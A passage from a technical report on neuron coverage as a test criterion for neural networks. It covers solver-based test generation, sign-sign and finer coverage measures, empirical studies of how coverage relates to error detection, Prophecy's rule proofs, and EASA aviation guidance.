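*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) takes a more general approach. Its tool, PyCT, tests the Python program that computes the network. PyCT treats one or a few input values as unknowns and keeps the rest fixed. Each time the program reaches an "if" that depends on the unknowns, PyCT records the condition that would have sent the program down the other branch, along with all the conditions leading up to that point. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy these conditions. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable",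 PyCT moves on to the next set.

PyCT searches for an input that changes the network's label and stops when it finds one. To limit the solver's work, it picks the input values with the most influence on the network's prediction. In one worked example, the solver changes a value in a small network from −0.8 to −10.28 to reach a new branch. The label stays the same, so the search continues.

The same method could search for inputs that activate silent neurons, because a ReLU is an "if" in the program. But an "unsatisfiable" answer would rule out only a small part of the input space, even less than one from DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic lets every pixel change and fixes only the states of neurons in earlier layers. PyCT fixes most of the pixels, and it can also fix the states of other neurons in the same layer if the program computes those first.

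### Coverage of whole sets of inputs

A test is normally a single input, but verification tools can push a whole set of inputs through a network and calculate which values each neuron can take. Yu (2020), in *Combining Reachable Set Computation with Neuron Coverage*, extends neuron coverage to such sets, using star sets to represent regions with flat sides. Yu added the method to the NNV verification toolbox and tried it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

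In the two-input example network, every input with x₁ between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1 activates neuron a₂, and none activates a₁ or b, so this set of inputs covers one neuron out of three. If x₂ can go up to 1, the set also contains (1, 1), which activates a₁, but most inputs in the set still don't. The tester then has to decide whether a neuron counts as covered when only some of the inputs activate it. Ordinary neuron coverage would count it, because one activating input is enough.

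Such a claim requires an exact calculation, since a positive upper limit from looser bounds leaves the question open. If the set contains all valid inputs, an exact calculation answers every coverage query at once, but the number of cases then grows as it does for a solver.

Yu also calculates the volume of the input set, which shows how much of the input space it takes up. This can support a claim such as "these tests cover 2% of the permitted inputs", which a finite number of test points can't support because they have no volume.

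### Pairs of neurons

Some coverage measures require much more than one input that activates each neuron. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced several based on MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which the aviation software standard DO-178C requires for the most critical code. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program acts only if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. To test the first condition, an engineer keeps b nonzero and c different from 4, then changes a from above 3 to below it. The outcome changes from "act" to "don't act", and only the first condition can be responsible.

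Sign-sign coverage, the SS-Cover condition in the ESBMC experiment, requires two inputs for each pair of neurons in neighboring layers. Switching from one input to the other must change the state of both neurons but of no other neuron in the earlier layer.

In the six-neuron network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) cover the pair of neurons 3 and 6. Both neurons are active only on (0, 1), and neurons 1 and 2 don't change state. The same inputs also cover the pair of neurons 3 and 5, since neuron 5 is active only on (1, 0).

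The network has nine such pairs, and only four can be covered. Three are impossible because they include neuron 2, which never activates. The neurons in the other two can each change state, but not in the required combination. For example, neurons 1 and 4 are each inactive only at (0, 0), so no two inputs can change the state of neuron 4 while neuron 1 stays the same. This rules out the pair of neurons 3 and 4. The highest possible sign-sign coverage is 44%, compared with 83% for neuron coverage.

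The number of requirements grows quickly with the width of the layers:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Pairs in neighboring hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 5 × 100 | 500 | 40,000 |
| 2 × 800 | 1,600 | 640,000 |

If each query took 20 seconds, checking neuron coverage for the five-layer network would take less than three hours, but checking sign-sign coverage would take more than nine days. The queries for pairs are also harder because each needs two copies of the network's variables.

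In their 2018 experiments with DeepConcolic, Sun and colleagues reduced the computation by testing only some of the neurons and starting from 1,000 images instead of one. For each neuron in a later layer, DeepConcolic picks the neuron in the previous layer that is closest to changing state on an existing test. Sun and colleagues still left out sign-sign coverage for the search that limits the number of changed pixels, because it took too long.

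Finding out first which neurons are stable can eliminate many of these queries. A stable neuron never changes state, so no pair that includes it can be covered. In a network with five layers of 100 neurons, each stable neuron in the middle three layers rules out 200 pairs. Always-active neurons are stable too, so a tester who plans to measure sign-sign coverage should keep the q variables in ISA.

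## What neuron coverage says about the quality of testing

A solver can determine whether a set of tests activates every reachable neuron, but this does not show whether those tests would reveal the network's mistakes.

The two-input example network shows that tests can cover every reachable neuron and still miss a mistake. Suppose the network is meant to report whether x₁ is larger than x₂, and its last step outputs "larger" if a₂ exceeds 0.2 and "not larger" otherwise. Since a₂ equals x₁ − x₂ whenever that difference is positive, the correct cutoff is zero. The tests (1, 1) and (1, 0) activate a₁ and a₂, and b is unreachable, so together they cover every reachable neuron. The network classifies both inputs correctly, but it is wrong whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.2 or less, which happens on 18% of the permitted square. The test (0.6, 0.5) would expose the mistake, even though it activates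 only a₂.

### The case for neuron coverage

One argument for coverage is that a neuron with an output of zero has no effect on later neurons, so a test can reveal a wrong weight on its outgoing connection only by activating it. If training had put a badly wrong weight on the connection leaving a₁, for example, only inputs with x₁ + x₂ above 1.9 could reveal it. Activating the neuron may not be enough, though. Since a₁ never exceeds 0.1, the wrong weight might not change the answer at the input the tester chose.

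Another argument is that tests with high coverage tend to be more varied. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites Pei and colleagues' finding that raising coverage tends to increase the distance between test inputs. This fits the earlier result that two images of different digits together activate more neurons than two images of the same digit. *DeepTest* also offered preliminary evidence that coverage rises with the number of defects found.

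Coverage also has the practical advantage that a tester can calculate it before paying anyone to label the images, because the calculation doesn't require the correct answers.

### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage produces better tests. They started from two adversarial attacks, methods that look for a small change to an input that makes the network answer wrongly. They gave each attack a second goal of spreading activity evenly across the neurons of a layer, which raises coverage by making inactive neurons more active. A weight between 0 and 100,000 set the importance of this goal.

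Each test suite began as 100 images, split equally among the classes, which the attack then altered. Varying the attack, its settings, the targeted layer and the weight produced 2,095 suites for eight networks. Four of the networks classify handwritten digits (two of these are fully connected), two classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and two steer a car.

They measured each suite's coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, after rescaling outputs within each layer, and correlated coverage with three qualities. The table summarizes the 64 correlations for each quality, counting those of at least 0.7 as strong.

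| Quality | How they measured it | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | Share of altered images that the network got wrong | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | Two standard scores for how realistic a set of images is | 1 | 44 |
| Output balance | How evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

The negative counts make coverage look worse than it is, because they include weak correlations. Of all the correlations with defects, 58% were below 0.3 in absolute value. The sign could also change with the threshold. For the larger fully connected network under one of the attacks, the correlation with defects was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. The defect results are therefore better evidence that coverage has no reliable relation to quality than that it does harm. The evidence of harm is stronger for naturalness.

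The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the highest weight. Part of this drop probably follows from the design, since adding a second goal to a search can be expected to worsen its results on the first.

Raising coverage can also unbalance a test suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, that a network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labeled 45% of the altered images as 8s. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making an image look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

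Tests generated by existing tools had the same problems. DeepXplore and DeepTest turned many driving scenes into completely white images but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer by such an image, so a "wrong" answer on it is not evidence of a fault in the network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether neuron coverage is the right goal. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. One image containing both covers both neurons, so coverage gives the tester no reason to add an image of a vehicle without a stop sign. In practice, a neuron may not stand for any one thing. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research in which the same neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

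They warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they don't conclude that it is useless. They didn't use a solver, but the warning applies to solver queries too. The target condition requires only that the neuron activate, so the input the solver finds need not look natural or cause the network to make a mistake.

### Why coverage is more informative for ordinary software

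*The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021), a presentation from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, explains why neuron coverage is not analogous to code coverage in ordinary software. In safety-related software, engineers derive tests from written requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests execute. If every test passes but some code never runs, the requirements may be incomplete, the software may do something unnecessary, or the test set may be missing a case. Engineers can fix each of these problems.

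This works because ordinary software has four properties that, according to Ashmore and Banks, neural networks lack:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| There is a complete set of requirements. | Networks solve open-ended problems that nobody can specify completely and unambiguously. |
| Engineers can break the requirements down into small parts. | Some breakdown may be possible, but not to a level that someone could code against. |
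| Behavior is closely linked to the structure of the code. | The link between neuron activations and behavior is indirect and poorly understood. |
| Measuring coverage is efficient. | Highly optimized hardware may not give access to individual activations. |

The last row matters least here because the networks that solvers handle are small enough for a tester to run on an ordinary computer and record every neuron. The first and third rows matter more. Neurons have no assigned purpose, so a proof that b is unreachable doesn't point to a design error the way it might for a chip. When the solver finds an input that activates a₁, the tester still needs a requirement to decide whether the network's output for that input is correct.

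Ashmore and Banks conclude that neuron coverage can't give the same confidence as coverage gives for ordinary software.

### Finer measures

One response to these objections is to demand more of the tests than a single activation per neuron. Guo and colleagues describe dozens of such measures in their 2025 survey, including these:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each neuron's range of values on the training data into k equal sections, and find the share of sections that the tests reach. |
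| Neuron boundary coverage | Find the share of the regions below and above the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Find the share of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training value. |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Find the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on some test. |
| Pairwise combination coverage | Find the share of on/off combinations that the tests produce, over all pairs of neurons in the same layer. |
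| Surprise coverage | Score how much each test's neuron values differ from those on the training data, divide the scores into bands, and find the share of bands that the tests reach. |
| NeuraL Coverage | Measure how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together, over the whole test set. |

Sign-sign coverage, described earlier, also belongs to this group.

Finer measures can catch mistakes that neuron coverage misses. Suppose a₂ ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data. With k = 4, the test (1, 1) reaches the lowest section, from 0 to 0.25, and a tester could reach the other three without seeing a wrong answer. With k = 10, reaching the section from 0.1 to 0.2 requires an input where x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.1 to 0.2, and the network gets every such input wrong. But a tester who doesn't know where the mistake is can't know that ten sections are enough.

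Pairwise combination coverage would also expose the mistake. It requires a test that activates a₁ and a₂ together, such as (1, 0.95). On any such input x₁ exceeds x₂ by less than 0.1, so the network gives the wrong answer. The measure catches this mistake only by luck, because it has no connection to the cutoff. It does meet the stop-sign objection, because the tests have to activate each neuron without the other wherever that is possible. But it imposes many requirements. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and therefore 19,800 on/off combinations, four for each pair.

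A solver's usefulness depends on the coverage measure, and a tester may not need one for k-multisection coverage. Each neuron's value in a ReLU network changes continuously with the input, so gradually blending one image into another takes the neuron through every value between its values on the two images. If ranges are the only input constraints, every blend is valid. A tester can therefore always cover all k sections for a neuron by blending the training images that gave it its lowest and highest values, although some blends, such as one of a 1 and an 8, may have no correct label.

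Strong neuron activation coverage is better suited to a solver. The solver runs the same query as in the rest of this report, but the threshold is the neuron's highest training value instead of zero. An "unsatisfiable" answer proves that no valid input can push the neuron above that threshold.

All of these measures except NeuraL Coverage involve a number that the tester has to choose or estimate from data, and the choice can decide the result. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured the coverage of ten image classifiers on 10,000 test images each. These are their results for two networks trained on CIFAR-10:

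| Measure | VGG, 11 layers | ResNet, 54 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.3 | 87.6% | 99.95% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.9 | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10,000 | 68.1% | 57.7% |

On both measures, the ResNet ranks higher at one threshold and the VGG ranks higher at the other. Ashmore and Banks suggest that a developer choosing between two networks that perform equally well could pick the one with better coverage, but these results show that the choice could depend on the threshold.

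### Which measures respond to errors and variety

Guo and colleagues also review 19 empirical studies of coverage, published between 2019 and 2025. The results for finding errors are mostly discouraging. Tests with high coverage did reveal many errors, but largely because the methods used to generate them already searched for adversarial inputs. On natural inputs, coverage based on neuron outputs had no significant correlation with the rate of wrong answers. Links to robustness and fairness were also weak.

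Some coverage measures respond to inputs that cause errors, while others respond to the variety of inputs. In an experiment described by Guo and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test sets of the same size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the share, but coverage based on neuron outputs did not. They then varied the number of classes in the test set. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose as they added classes, especially when the set had few classes at the start, while surprise coverage had only a limited correlation with the number of classes.

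Coverage is also a doubtful guide to which unlabeled inputs a tester should label first. In two of the studies, picking inputs for which the network's predictions were uncertain worked better. In a third, one version of surprise coverage did better than uncertainty. The evidence is narrow, since 64 of the 89 papers in the survey use the MNIST digits.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared seven measures, including neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and both boundary measures.

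To test whether coverage responds to errors, researchers took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had small changes, such as typing errors, that left the model's answer the same. The other had similar changes that made the answer wrong. Adding the second set to the original texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the first. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

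Coverage was a much better indicator of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets of many slight variations on a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model. In a similar comparison, 30 of 33 combinations ranked a set with two classes above sets with only one.

How well ordinary neuron coverage ranked the sets depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.75, it ranked them correctly for all three models in both comparisons. At 0.25, it did so for only one model in the first comparison and two in the second, partly because the texts already activated nearly every neuron. The original texts, for example, gave BERT 100% coverage. Image classifiers can have the same problem. A solver can still find inputs that activate the last few neurons at that threshold, but when coverage is already near 100%, it can differ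 only slightly between a varied test set and a repetitive one.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for inputs that cause errors. The search altered texts at random and kept those that raised coverage as starting points for further changes. Each strategy produced 10,000 new texts:

| Guidance | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
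| Strong neuron activation coverage | 18.01% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| All three measures | 20.45% |

Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference, while a search guided by all three measures found 29% more errors than an unguided search. The comparison used equal numbers of texts but not equal running time. Ren and colleagues report about 97 seconds with neuron coverage and 265 seconds with all three measures, but give no time for the unguided search. With the same running time, the unguided search might have narrowed the difference.

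These results seem to conflict with those from 2020, when raising coverage made the network's answers less balanced. The reason may be that the two experiments used coverage differently. Ren and colleagues measured it on sets whose variety they had already fixed, and the more varied sets usually had higher coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered images to raise coverage, and this could happen without adding variety, for example by making digits resemble an 8. The difference between text and images may also matter. If this explanation is right, coverage is more trustworthy for tests collected for other reasons than for tests generated to increase it.

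### Comparing data sets

Testers can measure coverage to compare data sets, without trying to raise it. Ashmore and Banks propose comparing the neurons activated by the training data with those activated by an independently collected test set. Suppose the training images activate 96 of 100 neurons and the test images activate 88 of the same 96. The tester can look at the training images that activate the other eight neurons. If they all show digits written with a thick pen, the test set probably lacks such digits.

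The comparison is useful even if nobody knows what the eight neurons do, because the images show what is missing. It also doesn't need a solver, since the training set already contains an activating input for each of the eight. A solver is useful only for the four neurons that neither set activates.

Ashmore and Banks also suggest monitoring a network's activations in operation. If a neuron that was inactive on all the training data activates, the input may be of a kind that the training data didn't include. If the neuron had been proved unreachable, then either the input violates the constraints or the proof doesn't apply to the deployed network, for example because of rounding.

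### Proving what an activation pattern implies

Neuron coverage records that a neuron was active, without linking this to the network's answer. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that looks for such links and tries to prove them. Ashmore and Banks had already listed the 2019 research behind it among the techniques that partly make up for missing requirements. Prophecy works in four steps:

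1. It runs many inputs through the network and records which neurons in a chosen layer are active, or their exact values.
2. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's answer from these records.
3. It turns each path through the tree that always leads to the same answer into a rule, such as "if neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, the answer is 5".
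4. It uses the Marabou solver to search for an input that fits the rule but gets a different answer. If the result is "unsatisfiable" for every other answer, it has proved the rule for the inputs covered by the search.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. One rule for the digit 5 held for 4,332 training images and took 15 seconds to prove. But this rule applies to the ten-neuron layer, whose outputs appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above about 2,203 and the scores for eight of the other nine digits to be below that, so most of the proof follows directly from the rule.

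A rule for the digit 2 is a better test of the method because it uses on/off states in the previous layer. The rule fitted 917 training images. Marabou proved that no input covered by the search could be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules do. Prophecy finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel among the training images that fit the rule, does the same for each neuron in the layer, and searches only within those ranges. If the proof fails, it narrows the search, first to the neuron values of a single image and finally to that image alone. The last step always succeeds, but it shows no more than running the network on the image would.

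Even a complete proof shows only what the network answers, and that answer may be wrong. For example, the network could classify an input that fits the rule for 5 as a 5 even though it looks like noise to a person. To prove that an answer is correct, the tester has to write a formula for what counts as correct.

In the two-input example this is easy, because the requirement is that the network output "larger" exactly when x₁ > x₂. The solver can prove that the output is correct whenever a₂ is inactive, which covers half of the permitted square. If it then searches for an input where x₁ > x₂ but the output is "not larger", it finds a mistake such as (0.6, 0.5), which the tests missed despite covering every reachable neuron. A digit classifier has no such formula for the right answer, so the tester has to use narrower requirements, such as that small changes to an image of a known 5 don't change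 the output.

### Aviation guidance

European aviation regulators also see a role for formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include SMT solving, in checking requirements of this narrower kind. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace and published the results in April 2023. They found that these methods can help assess whether a machine-learning model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. Such assessments serve several certification objectives in EASA's guidance for machine-learning applications.

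The project's practical example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. The network should be stable, meaning that a slight change in a sensor reading shouldn't change the estimate drastically. A solver can check this by searching for two similar readings with very different estimates. Knowing which neurons the readings activate doesn't show whether the network is stable.

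EASA's report doesn't recommend a particular method or tool, and lists scalability as a problem that needs more research. The agency's summary of the project doesn't mention neuron coverage, so it is unclear whether the agency asks applicants to measure it in its guidance. EASA does demand full coverage of the operational design domain, but this means coverage of operating conditions rather than neurons.
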